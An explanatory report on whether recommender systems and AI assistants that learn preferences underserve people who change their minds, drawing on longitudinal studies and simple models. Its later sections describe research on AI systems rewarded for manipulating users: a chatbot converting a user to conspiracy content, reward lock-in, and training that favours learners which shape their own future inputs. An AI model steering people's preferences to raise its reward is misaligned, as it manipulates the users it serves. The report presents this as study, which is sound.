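# Do AI systems that learn preferences underserve people who change their minds?

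## How systems learn preferences and how preferences change

Recommender systems rank items for a person, such as videos, products or songs, using records of what that person and other people have done. AI assistants are chat programs, such as ChatGPT, that answer questions and carry out tasks, and several now keep notes on their users. Both infer what people want from what they did or said before, which works well as long as people go on wanting the same things. Preference instability is any difference over time in what a person chooses or says they want, whatever the cause, and it may put some people at a disadvantage. The question matters most for adolescents, people in crisis, people with mental illness and people whose moral views are changing, though only surveys that follow people over time can show how unstable the preferences of any of these groups are.

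In an invented but ordinary case, Tom's hobby for three years was barbecue. He watched grilling videos most evenings, bought a smoker and two thermometers, and asked a chat assistant how long to rest a brisket. In March he read about how farmers raise pigs and gave up meat for good. He told his wife, but he didn't think to record the change in any of the software he used.

In April, Tom's history on the video feed still consists of several hundred grilling videos and some subscriptions he hasn't got round to cancelling. YouTube compares each viewer's habits with those of similar viewers. Its homepage relies mainly on watch history, but it also uses other signals, including searches, subscriptions, likes and satisfaction surveys. The shopping site has Tom's orders, page views, searches and returns, all of which Amazon uses to build its profiles, according to its report to EU regulators (Amazon,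 2026). Amazon keeps a profile of the products a customer might like for up to 13 months. The assistant may have a note that Tom enjoys smoking brisket at weekends. All of this is correct as history, but it becomes an outdated preference the next time the software uses it to choose something for him. An outdated preference is one that a system still acts on after the person has given it up.

### Three ways of learning a preference

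The most common method in online shops is collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the behaviour of others. In the user-based version, the software finds people whose histories resemble a user's and looks for things they liked that the user has not seen. In an example from *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), three users who share a viewer's taste in films all liked *Forrest Gump*, so it goes to the top of that viewer's list. Amazon's item-to-item method, according to Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's recommendation algorithm*, starts from a customer's recent purchases and looks up related products. It counts B as related to A if buyers of A are more likely to buy B than the average customer is. Simple counts of joint purchases would have led it to recommend widely bought items, such as Harry Potter books and trash bags, to everybody. *Offline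 Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes another variant, matrix factorisation, which gives every person and every item a list of numbers and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The software finds the numbers that best reproduce past behaviour, and nobody decides in advance what they stand for.

For Tom, this means that his old neighbours stay his neighbours until his new activity outweighs three years of old activity. The system's catch-up time is the number of interactions this takes. A method that uses only recent purchases should catch up sooner. Tom's suggestions can also change when his preferences haven't, since customers' lists change with the interests of other customers like them, according to Amazon's *Recommendations* page. Some of the record never reflected his own wants, which is why Amazon's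 *Improve Your Recommendations* page lets people exclude gifts.

Amazon's engineers learned how much the order of events can matter when they built a neural network for its film service, Prime Video. The first version ignored when people had watched each film, and it did worse than a list of the fortnight's most popular films. The engineers then sorted the records by date and trained the network to predict what people would watch in the next week or two. This version did twice as well as the item-to-item method, measured by how many customers watched at least one of the top six suggestions within two weeks. Amazon Science attributes the earlier failure to viewers' preference for recent releases, so the gain is good evidence that time matters but rather weak evidence that the network got better at detecting people like Tom.

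A second method works from pairwise choices: a person sees two options and picks one. The usual tool for turning such choices into preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a score. If option A has score a and option B has score b, then

P(person picks A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

When two options have equal scores, the person is equally likely to pick either. If A's score is 1.1 higher than B's, the person picks A about three times in four. Developers use the same formula to train language models. People compare two answers to the same prompt, a "reward model" learns to score the preferred answers higher, and training then steers the language model towards high-scoring answers. These scores come from many people's pooled judgments, but researchers also fit the formula to one person's choices.

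The basic Bradley–Terry model gives each option a fixed score, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Suppose Tom picked the meat recipe over the vegetable recipe fifty times before March, and the vegetable recipe fifty times after. The model uses only the totals, so it gives the two recipes equal scores and predicts a fifty per cent chance that his next dinner will be meat, when the right answer is close to zero. A man who had picked at random all along would get the same scores. The basic model can therefore represent random inconsistency but not a change of mind. Statisticians have built variants in which each score can change over time, and these can in principle tell the two men apart.

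The third method is an assistant's memory of past conversations, which is stored as text, while the other two methods use numbers. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes how this memory developed in ChatGPT. It began in April 2024 with saved memories, short notes that ChatGPT wrote during a chat, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember something. Since April 2025, a background process has also gone through past chats to compile a picture of the user. The 2026 version maintains a summary that users can read and correct.

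Users dictate few of these notes. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had requested their data under European privacy law and then donated it. Of the 2,050 memory entries in the histories, only 84 (4%) followed a message containing a word like "remember" or "store". A keyword search will miss some politely phrased requests, but hardly enough to account for the other 96%. About half the entries (52%) recorded something psychological, such as a fear, a wish or a belief. 84% of entries rested directly on what the user had said, which suggests that most were well founded when written, but this figure doesn't measure whether they were still true a year later.

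OpenAI acknowledges that saved memories go out of date. In its example, a traveller asks for a dinner tip in Singapore and keeps getting Singapore restaurants after flying home. The company's score for accuracy over time rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. But software can work out when a trip ends, and Tom's change of mind had no such date. Tom may be able to correct the assistant's note with a single sentence, an advantage he doesn't have with the video feed. Deleting the old brisket chat may not be enough, because OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that a saved memory can remain after the conversation it came from is deleted.

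### Four kinds of instability

Tom is the clean case. Much of what looks in a record like a change of preference is something else.

Response noise occurs when a person gives different answers to the same question but the underlying preference hasn't changed. For example, a hotel guest asked how much breakfast matters to her might tap four out of five one day and three the next, when she is in a hurry, even though she cares about breakfast as much as before. Fluctuation is movement back and forth between real preferences, as when a coffee drinker wants only tea whenever he has a cold.

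In a lasting change, a person replaces one preference with another and keeps the new one, as Tom did. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways this can happen, including adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and deliberate effort, such as practising an art form to come to appreciate it. Not all of these leave a person better informed. For example, someone may stop wanting what poverty has put out of reach, and that change may also be permanent.

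A momentary choice can also conflict with a considered preference, which is what a person wants on reflection. The person has both wants at once, so neither need have changed. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. A host who refills the bowl may not be helping the guest. Their mathematical model applies this to a platform. Each item has some probability p of appealing to the user's impulsive self, which goes straight on to the next item. The reflective self can decide whether to leave only when an item does not appeal to the impulsive self. Once the reflective self has had enough, the user still consumes an average of p/(1 − p) unwanted items, which is one item if p is 0.5 and nine if p is 0.9. The platform observes only a longer session, which it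 would also observe if the user were enjoying the content more.

One record can fit all four, which is a problem for any system that learns from behaviour. Suppose a recipe site shows a user one meat dish and one vegetable dish every Sunday. The user clicks the meat dish for the first three weeks and the vegetable dish for the next three.

| What lies behind the clicks | The story | What would serve the user on the seventh Sunday |
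|---|---|---|
| Response noise | The user likes both equally and clicks whichever photo catches the eye | Either dish |
| Fluctuation | The user wants lighter food in hot weather, and the last three Sundays were hot | It depends on the forecast |
| Lasting change | The user gave up meat after the third Sunday | The vegetable dish, and no more meat |
| Momentary choice against considered preference | The user meant to eat vegetables all along and gave in three times | The vegetable dish, even if the next click would have gone to meat |

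The first explanation is chance. A person with no leaning either way would produce this run or its mirror image only about once in 32 tries, but on a site with a million such users, that is still some 31,000 people. A longer record would help rule out chance, which is no longer a serious explanation after fifty straight weeks of vegetables, but it would help much less with the other three explanations.

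In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people on several different days which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They could have been tired, but they could equally have been working out what they thought. A system ought to ignore changes caused by fatigue and follow those that reflect what people have worked out. The researchers concluded that choices alone cannot show why a person changed, and that systems would also need people's reasons.

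The newest preference is not always the right one to serve. In an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for junk food. She later tells it to forget all that and order her a burger. The assistant can't tell from these two messages alone whether the first instruction is outdated or still her considered preference.

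### Four ways to be worse off

People with unstable preferences might get less accurate service. Researchers mainly measure accuracy with error rates and ranking scores. The error rate is the share of predictions that are wrong. Ranking scores such as NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the items a person wanted are near the top of the list. No system can remove the errors caused by random variation in a person's own responses.

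A longer catch-up time is a different complaint, because it affects only people whose preferences have changed and ends once the system has learned the new ones. The harm done by outdated recommendations depends less on how often they appear than on what they recommend. Tom can scroll past a brisket, but someone who has just stopped drinking may find a wine offer harder to ignore.

The last possibility is that a system pressures users to stay as they were. Carroll and colleagues call the extreme form "reward lock-in" and illustrate it with a therapy chatbot. The developer learns what a user called Charlie likes at the outset, then trains the chatbot to maximise his satisfaction over many sessions, judging every session by those initial likes. If Charlie started out endorsing an unhealthy pattern of thought, the training rewards the chatbot for encouraging it, even if he would otherwise have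 come to question it. Judging each moment by the user's current preferences can instead reward the system for changing them. In another of their examples, Bob rates his first dose of conspiracy content at −100 and, once it has converted him, every later dose at +100. Over anything longer than two steps, the best-scoring policy is to convert him. These constructed examples show what certain training objectives would reward, but they don't show that any chatbot on the market behaves this way.

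Each of these disadvantages needs its own evidence. A person with stable preferences but noisy answers is hard to predict, yet has no catch-up time because there is no change to learn. A music service can guess badly for years without harming anyone. Pressure can even improve measured accuracy, through a feedback loop in which the system's choices shape the behaviour it learns from. If a feed full of brisket wears down Tom's resolve and he clicks on brisket, the prediction comes true and the error rate falls.

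## Longitudinal surveys of who changes and how much

These disadvantages fall especially on adolescents or people in crisis only if their preferences change more than other people's, or in a different way. To show this, a study needs to question people repeatedly and include a comparison group, which is usually missing.

### Everyday preferences around life events

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people to learn how often preferences change, so that they could build a realistic test of AI assistants. Participants completed seven surveys over 13 weeks and supplied 83,024 ratings. In each survey, they rated 52 everyday preferences, from spicy food to taking risks, on a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next fortnight and rated six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later, they reported whether it had happened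 and rated the six again.

The researchers had complete ratings for 470 experiences that had happened or were under way. For 17.5% of them, two to five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points, for instance from 6 to 3. The share is 70% with a threshold of one point, 46% with two and 7% with four.

Some of the 17.5% is probably response noise. If every rating had a 13% chance of jumping three points at random, about 18% of experiences would pass the test without any preference having changed. With a 5% chance, only about 3% would. The repeated ratings of the 52 standing preferences could help show which rate is more accurate. Participants chose the six preferences they thought the experience might affect, so six picked at random would probably have moved less.

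Nearly all participants were between 18 and 39, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. The survey therefore gives a rough idea of how often young, educated adults change over two weeks, but it doesn't allow a comparison with adolescents or people who are ill.

### Adolescence and the impressionable years

According to the impressionable-years hypothesis, people's attitudes change easily in late adolescence and early adulthood and much less easily afterwards. Krosnick and Alwin, in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (1989), tested this against the rival hypothesis that people become gradually more resistant to change throughout their lives. They used American election studies from 1956 to 1980 that had questioned the same people several times.

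Three rounds of questions are much better than two, because they let researchers separate response noise from real change. In the simplest version of the method, noise reduces the correlation between any two rounds by the same factor, r. Real change reduces it by a further factor, s, for each interval that passes. So

correlation between rounds 1 and 2 = r × s

correlation between rounds 1 and 3 = r × s²

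Dividing the lower line by the upper one gives s. If both correlations are 0.6, s is 1 and all the inconsistency is noise. If the upper correlation is 0.6 and the lower is 0.48, s is 0.8 and people have been changing their minds.

Krosnick and Alwin fitted a more elaborate model of this type, and the results supported the impressionable years hypothesis. People aged 66 to 83 also gave less consistent answers over time, but in the model this reflected noise rather than changing attitudes. However, several large surveys since then have found that people become easier to persuade again in late adulthood.

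These surveys covered the electorate, so they would not have included fifteen-year-olds. Macmillan Learning's *Young Adults’ Social-Political Beliefs Differ From Those of Their Elders*, a textbook author's blog post, extends the pattern to teenagers, reporting that attitudes tend to change more from 15 to 25 than from 55 to 65 in surveys that follow the same people. The post is second-hand evidence, and the pattern doesn't hold for every attitude. Some racial attitudes, for example, are already largely settled by voting age.

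Age itself seems to affect how easily people change, at least in their political attitudes. *Opening "Openness to Change"* compares younger and older people with the same level of exposure to the Watergate scandal and finds that the young were more sensitive to it. Young people might also change more because more happens to them, such as leaving home, starting jobs and meeting new people. If that were the whole explanation, a 45-year-old going through a divorce might be as unstable as a student, and age would be the wrong thing to look at.

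Personality also settles gradually with age. Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The Rank-Order Consistency of Personality Traits From Childhood to Old Age*, pooled 152 longitudinal studies and estimated how well people keep their place relative to others of their age over about seven years. The correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years and 0.64 at age 30, and it levelled off at around 0.74 between 50 and 70. Bleidorn, Schwaba and colleagues (2022), in *Personality Stability and Change*, found that it levels off earlier, in young adulthood. In both papers, personality is less stable in adolescence than in middle age. But someone can stay just as sociable while losing interest in every band they used to like, so records of what teenagers listen to are more direct evidence of how tastes change.

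### Who contradicts themselves

Changing over several years is different from being inconsistent within an hour, and younger people are more consistent within an hour. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which a large sample of Dutch adults divided tokens between two accounts in 25 rounds. The computer varied the terms in each round. People contradict themselves if they choose split A when they could have had split B, and then in another round choose B when A was available for less. The researchers scored how close each person's choices came to being free of such contradictions.

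People with higher incomes and more education were more consistent. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on consistency had 15–19% more household wealth, and the link remained after controlling for other differences between households. In the 2011 working paper, younger participants were also more consistent than older ones.

All 25 rounds took place in one sitting, so the score is closer to a measure of response noise than of changing preferences. It fits well with what Krosnick and Alwin found in their oldest group. Older people may have a higher noise floor, which is the lowest prediction error any system can reach given the noise in their responses. Younger people may give less noisy answers but change their preferences more lastingly. A recommender could then be wrong equally often about an older user and a younger one. Its errors about the younger user would mostly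 disappear once it had learned the new preferences, but many of its errors about the older user would remain however much data it collected.

This counts against the idea that adolescents are the hard cases, but only to a limited extent, because everyone in the experiment was an adult and dividing tokens is not much like choosing videos. The income result is arguably more worrying. If it carries over to ordinary choices, these systems would serve poorer and less educated people less accurately even if those people never changed their minds.

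### Suicidal crises

A wish to die is a stated preference, so changes in it count as preference instability. It is also one of the few preferences that researchers have measured several times a day.

In *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors*, Kleiman, Turner and colleagues (2017) sent four phone prompts a day to 54 adults who had attempted suicide in the past year and to 36 psychiatric inpatients. At each prompt, participants rated their desire to kill themselves, their intention to do so and their ability to resist the urge. In the first group, 29% of ratings differed by at least one standard deviation from the next rating, a few hours later, as did 28% in the second group.

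That standard deviation is each person's own, so the measure captures how jumpy the ratings were but not how far they moved. Random draws from a bell curve would jump by that much about 48% of the time, which suggests that the ratings were volatile but carried over to some extent from one prompt to the next. Movement within individuals made up 47% of the variance among those who had attempted suicide and 33% among the inpatients; the rest came from differences between people. Neither group showed a clear trend over time, so the movement looks like fluctuation with some response noise, not lasting change.

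Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues, in *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking* (2023), followed 105 adults with recent suicidal thoughts for 42 days. They sent widely spaced survey prompts and, on some days, added bursts of prompts ten minutes apart. Elevated states lasted one to three hours on average. From the widely spaced prompts alone, the researchers would have estimated that a severe state of suicidal desire lasted 9.5 hours; with the bursts, they estimated 1.4 hours. A researcher or chat assistant that checks on a person only a few times a day could therefore badly overestimate how long such a state lasts.

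Most of these people were not in an elevated state most of the time. Zero was the most common answer about desire for 56% of them and about intent for 74%. Fifteen never reported any intent.

Großmann, Lühr and colleagues (2026), in *Variability and Influencing Factors of Suicidal Ideation in Adolescents*, prompted 51 inpatients aged 12 to 18 seven times a day for a week. Changes within individuals accounted for 42% of the variance in suicidal ideation, though some of the adolescents hardly varied. That figure is inside the range Kleiman and colleagues found for adults. The studies' scales and settings differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but it does not support researchers' usual assumption that adolescents fluctuate more than adults.

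Suicidal thoughts can pass within an afternoon but keep coming back for years. *Suicidal Ideation After Discharge From Psychiatric Hospital* (Ryberg, Diep and colleagues, 2026) followed 36 Norwegian adults for ten days after they left hospital and found no significant change in the average intensity of their suicidal thoughts. *A Proof of Concept Study on Individual Trends in Suicidal Ideation* (Nuij, van Ballegooijen and colleagues, 2023) reports that about a third of people with suicidal thoughts still have them two years later.

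Behaviour can also change when the urge behind it does not. *The Short-Term Course of Nonsuicidal Self-Injury Among Individuals Seeking Psychiatric Treatment* describes patients whose urges to injure themselves were no weaker on average by the end of the study, but who had become more confident that they could resist and less likely to injure themselves. They were probably getting better at acting on a considered preference, but software that tracked only their behaviour might infer that they had stopped wanting to injure themselves.

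These findings don't show that people in crisis have unstable tastes in general. People without suicidal thoughts would presumably answer zero at every prompt, so they would be a useless comparison group on this question. A better study would ask people in and out of crisis to rate ordinary wants, such as company, food or entertainment, several times a day.

### Mental illness and treatment preferences

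Doctors have reason to care whether treatment preferences last, because people use advance directives to set out the care they want if they later become unable to decide. A directive is of little use if the person would have changed their mind by then.

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nguyen and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that asked people about their end-of-life care preferences more than once. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Inpatients and seriously ill outpatients were generally more stable than older adults without a serious illness, the opposite of what we would expect if illness made people more likely to change their minds. But most of this evidence concerns physical illness.

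In *The Effect of Depression Treatment on Elderly Patients' Preferences for Life-Sustaining Medical Therapy*, Ganzini, Lee and colleagues (1994) interviewed older inpatients with depression before and after treatment. Most of those who recovered did not want more life-sustaining care than before. Those who did want more had mainly been more severely depressed and more hopeless at the start. A diagnosis of depression alone would therefore have been a poor predictor of whose preferences were about to change, and severity would have been a better one.

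In some conditions, preferences are too rigid. People with anorexia nervosa may go on restricting their food for years, despite the harm to their health and their families' pleas. A recommender that learned from their behaviour might predict it very accurately, and so score well on the users it was harming. Research on suicidal thoughts also suggests that neither stability nor instability is a reliable sign that somebody is doing well. Ryberg and colleagues cite one study that linked a recent suicide attempt to intense thoughts that barely varied, and another that linked intense, highly variable thoughts to hopelessness and past trauma.

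### Whether people see their own changes coming

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argue in *The End of History Illusion* that people cannot foresee how they will change. If so, users cannot tell the software about those changes in advance. The researchers asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personality, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, or would change in the next ten. They compared, for instance, the forecasts of 30-year-olds with the recollections of 40-year-olds, who were looking back on the same decade of life. Young, middle-aged and older people all recalled more change than people ten years younger expected.

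People may exaggerate how different they used to be. The researchers could partly answer this objection for personality, because the change people recalled was close to the change measured in a separate survey that tested the same adults twice, about ten years apart. They had no equivalent check for tastes.

A statistical objection seems more serious. Suppose a woman is equally likely to like jazz two points more or two points less in ten years. Her best forecast is no change, although she is certain to change by two points. Forecasts like hers will always predict less change than occurs, even when people have no illusions about how much they will change. The objection loses its force where most people shift in the same direction, because they could have forecast that shift.

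People do not seem to underestimate how much they will change over a single day. In *Do people know how suicidal they will be?*, Coppersmith, Jaroszewski and colleagues (2024) asked 94 adults with recent suicidal thoughts to predict each night how strong their desire to kill themselves would be the next day. The predictions were exactly right on 35% of days, too high on 37% and too low on 27%, and the average error was small. If anything, participants overestimated how strong the desire would be.

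The survey by Li and colleagues could help fill the large gap between a day and a decade. At each round, participants also predicted how they would rate the same preferences in every later round. These predictions allow a test that doesn't rely on memory, though the statistical objection would still apply.

### Which groups are less stable

The premise holds best for young adults, whose political attitudes change more over several years than those of middle-aged people. It probably extends to younger adolescents, but the evidence there is thinner and mostly concerns personality and broad attitudes rather than the tastes that recommenders learn. In people in suicidal crisis, the wish to die fluctuates within hours, but these studies don't show whether their other desires do too. Mental illness is too broad a category for one answer, because some people's preferences shift as they recover while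 others' hardly change.

People whose moral views are changing have unstable views by definition, so the open questions about them are how many there are and how fast they change. They are not all young. Macmillan Learning notes that most Americans, whatever their age, have become more accepting of same-sex marriage over the past half-century. Software has plenty of time to adapt to a change that takes decades, but not to one that takes a week, as when someone gives up meat.

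## Theory: why stable users are easier to serve

Simple arithmetic gives a fair idea of how long software needs to adapt to someone and how much error remains afterwards. Both depend partly on engineers' choices.

### Error that a better model cannot remove

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the average squared error a model makes about a group of people into three parts:

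error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the scatter of people's answers around the best possible prediction. Bias is the gap between that best prediction and the model's typical prediction. Variance is how much the model's predictions would change if it had trained on a different sample. All three are measured as squared distances, so they can be added together.

Suppose two hotel guests, Ann and Ben, both rate the importance of breakfast at four out of five on average, but Ann's ratings have a variance of 0.25 and Ben's have a variance of 1. A model with no bias or variance of its own predicts four for both, and its average squared error is still 0.25 for Ann and 1 for Ben, which are their noise floors. Ben's error is four times Ann's, although the hotel treats them identically and could not predict either any better.

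Chen and colleagues prove that when two groups differ in noise, no model can have the same error for both unless it gets more information or takes on extra bias or variance. The hotel could equalise the errors by predicting 4.87 for Ann, but that would raise her error to 1 without lowering Ben's. So an accuracy gap alone doesn't show that anyone built the system badly.

Noise in this theorem includes everything the available data can't explain, so it can be well above a person's true noise floor, and more information can reduce it. On a recipe site, for example, a cook who wants lighter food in hot weather looks erratic without weather data but fairly predictable with it. Some fluctuation presumably has a cause like this that the system could record but doesn't.

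Ordinary engineering can reduce bias and variance. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict from census records whether people earned over $50,000, and it missed high-earning women more often than high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 cut that gap by 40%. In a test on book reviews, the squared error was 0.358 for female authors and 0.224 for male authors, and the researchers think that more reviews of women's books might close the gap completely. So even when a group's members seem unpredictable, its high error may not all be irreducible noise.

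A shared model also tends to suit the largest group best. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) gives an example in which one straight line has to fit two groups, one twice the size of the other. Noisy measurements flatten the line and pull predictions towards the middle, so the model underestimates the smaller group, whose values are higher. A recommender with a patchy record of an unusual user would probably err in the same way, by guessing something more ordinary.

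All of this describes people at a single moment, and Chen and colleagues leave changing populations to future work. A lasting change in someone's preferences mostly adds bias, because the system still typically predicts the old preference. How long the bias lasts depends on how much weight the system gives to new evidence.

### One learning rate for everybody

The simplest system that learns over time is a running average:

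m_new = (1 − a) × m_old + a × x

Here m is the system's estimate of what someone wants, x is the latest observation, and a is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. Commercial recommenders are far more complicated, but their engineers must also decide how quickly new behaviour should outweigh old.

After a lasting change, each interaction multiplies the weight of the old preference by (1 − a), so a share of (1 − a)ⁿ remains after n interactions. A higher rate forgets faster, but it also lets more response noise into the estimate. If one observation has variance σ², each update shrinks the estimate's existing variance V by a factor of (1 − a)² and adds a²σ². The two effects balance when

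V = (1 − a)²V + a²σ², which gives V = σ² × a/(2 − a)

| | a = 0.05 | a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old preference left after 20 interactions | 36% | 1% |
| Interactions until the new preference outweighs the old | 14 | 4 |
| Variance of the settled estimate, as a multiple of σ² | 0.026 | 0.111 |

With the slower rate, Tom would have to pick the vegetable recipe 14 times before the site stopped classifying him as a meat eater. With the faster rate he would need only four picks, but the estimates for users whose preferences hadn't changed would be more than four times as noisy.

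Now suppose that nine users in ten never change, and the tenth shifts by two standard deviations of response noise every 100 interactions. A shift of size d adds a total squared error of d²/(a(2 − a)) while the system catches up. The rate a that gives the lowest average error is about 0.18 for the changers alone, but about 0.06 for the whole population, because the stable majority dominates the average.

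| Extra squared error, where the noise floor is 1 | a = 0.06 | a = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable users | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Changers | 0.37 | 0.22 |

An engineer who tunes the system for the best overall accuracy will choose a rate of 0.06. The changers then wait about 11 interactions for the new preference to outweigh the old. A rate of 0.18 would shorten the wait to four interactions but triple the extra error for everybody else. This is the clearest theoretical reason to expect a disadvantage for changers. A shared rate and a stable majority are enough to produce it, even without bad motives or careless design.

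If each person had their own rate, the stable users' extra error in this example would fall almost to zero and the changers' to 0.22, shrinking the gap between them from 0.34 to 0.22. Some gap would remain because any system needs several observations to tell a change from noise.

A personal rate would also fail Tom. He ate meat contentedly for years, so a rate based on his own history would be close to zero, and the system would take longer to catch up with him than it does now. Personal rates suit people who change often. A system would serve someone who changes once better if it learned faster after several answers in a row that it didn't predict, although it would then mistake some people's noisy answers for a change of mind.

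The best learning rate is higher for people who change their minds more and lower for people whose answers are noisier. If the standard deviation of the changers' response noise doubled, their best rate would fall from 0.18 to about 0.10. The surveys suggest that older people may answer more noisily and younger people may change more. If so, a shared rate could be too fast for older people and too slow for younger people.

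Fluctuating preferences are even harder to track. Suppose someone switches between two preferences, coded 0 and 1, every five interactions. Ignoring response noise, a system that always guessed 0.5 would have an average squared error of 0.25. The running average has an error of 0.26 with a = 0.05 and 0.28 with a = 0.2. The faster system does worse because it has only just caught up with each preference when the person switches back. It would do better with longer swings, but for quick ones the system needs information about what triggers them, such as a cold, a hot day or a bad night.

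### Interests the system never shows

The running average also assumes that every interaction provides evidence about the preference being estimated. But recommenders mostly get reactions to what they choose to show, so they detect a lost interest more easily than a new one. When Tom stops clicking on grilling videos, each ignored video lowers the estimate of how much he likes them. If he has also become curious about lentils, the system gets no evidence of that until it shows him a lentil video.

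A video feed could take a long time to discover that a user who used to watch grilling videos is now interested in vegetarian cooking. Suppose it gives 5% of its slots to videos chosen at random, and one video in 200 is about vegetarian cooking. On average, one slot in 4,000 would then show him a randomly chosen vegetarian cooking video. The wait is much shorter if he searches for "lentil curry", or if many people who stop watching grilling videos move on to vegetables and collaborative filtering picks up the pattern. Users whose interests change are therefore at the greatest disadvantage when they don't search or can't yet name what they want. A fourteen-year-old looking for a new kind of music may well be in that position.

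Simulations show how such a loop could develop. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) modelled five recommender systems, each with one user and 100 items, over 5,000 steps. At each step the system showed five items and the user clicked on some, all or none of them. For the items that came to dominate, each click made the user slightly more interested and each non-click slightly less. Four of the systems soon narrowed both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests to five items. The fifth, which recommended items at random, avoided this, but the user's interests still drifted slowly towards extremes.

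More accurate systems narrowed the user's interests faster. Two systems with perfect knowledge of the user did so fastest, ahead of two that learned by trial and error. The best remedy Jiang and colleagues found was to keep exploring at random while adding new items at a steady rate.

These results depend on the assumption that interest feeds on itself. The paper also analyses a simpler rule, under which

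next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

If k is positive, interest in an item that keeps appearing generally grows without limit. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at a fixed level however often the system shows the item. Someone who is sick of brisket by the fiftieth video has a negative k. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the real dynamics are usually unknown, so the simulation shows what would happen to people with a positive k, but not how many such people there are.

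A feedback loop can do harm even when nobody's preferences change. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. They compared recommenders that trained once with recommenders that retrained at every step on behaviour their own recommendations had already influenced. To see whether users' consumption was becoming too similar, they paired each user with the most similar other user, measured the overlap in what the two had consumed, and subtracted the overlap that ideal recommendations would have produced.

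The excess overlap soon faded after a single round of training but kept growing with repeated training, and users got no more value from what they consumed. Users who got less value tended to have more excess overlap with their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people whose tastes fit poorly into the model's few dimensions may lose the most.

These simulated users never changed their minds, so the result is about people with unusual tastes, not people whose tastes change. It could extend to someone like Tom, because three years of brisket followed by a month of lentils is an unusual history, and the users with the most similar histories probably still grill meat. But Tom would stop being unusual once the system gave less weight to his older choices, whereas a user with rare, settled tastes would still be badly served.

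Newer simulations use more data on real behaviour. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) starts from real datasets, retrains the recommender every month for two simulated years and gives each user as many interactions per day as that person actually had. An "adoption rate" sets how often users follow the recommender rather than choosing for themselves. Making this explicit is an improvement, because a feedback loop has little effect on people who mostly ignore the recommender. But the simulation estimates each user's appetite for new items from their past data, so it would probably miss someone who suddenly became more adventurous.

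Evidence from real customers is mixed, and some of it contradicts the idea that recommendations narrow people's choices. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a study in which two kinds of collaborative filtering led individual customers to buy a wider variety of products, but sales across all customers became more concentrated because people were trying the same new products. On the furniture site Wayfair, recommendations increased the variety of searches and sales across all customers. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues cite an analysis of the film site MovieLens in which both recommendations and viewing became narrower over time. According to the review in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), even large experiments have reached opposite conclusions.

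Variety is also an imperfect measure of whether people can change. A shop could sell Tom a wider range of goods by adding charcoal, aprons and a third thermometer, all of which serve an interest he already has. To test the asymmetry, researchers would have to find people who had recently gained an interest and measure how long it took to appear in their recommendations.

### Whether systems gain by making people predictable

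If someone chooses between two kinds of video by tossing a coin, no system can predict their choice correctly more than half the time. But if a system could change that person so that they picked the same kind nine times in ten, it could be right 90% of the time. On this view, systems serve unpredictable people badly and also have an incentive to make them more predictable.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made this argument about social media for years. In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), he said that the way to maximise clicks is to send a person content that "turns them into somebody else who is more susceptible to clicking". He said algorithms had learned to do this, "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built", but conceded that nobody outside the companies could check because the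 companies keep the data to themselves.

One objection is that many recommenders train only to get the next click, so they should have nothing to gain from changing a user, which helps only later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested how reliable this protection is. They had a learning algorithm predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction in any round was zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number made the other less variable in the next round, so a slightly worse prediction now would make later predictions easier.

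The ordinary algorithm kept predicting about zero. The researchers then added population-based training, a common technique that runs many copies of a learner in parallel and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often made the bad prediction that improved their later results. The goal hadn't changed, but the selection step favoured copies that happened to have made their own later task easier. A developer could therefore introduce the incentive unintentionally by changing how the system trains.

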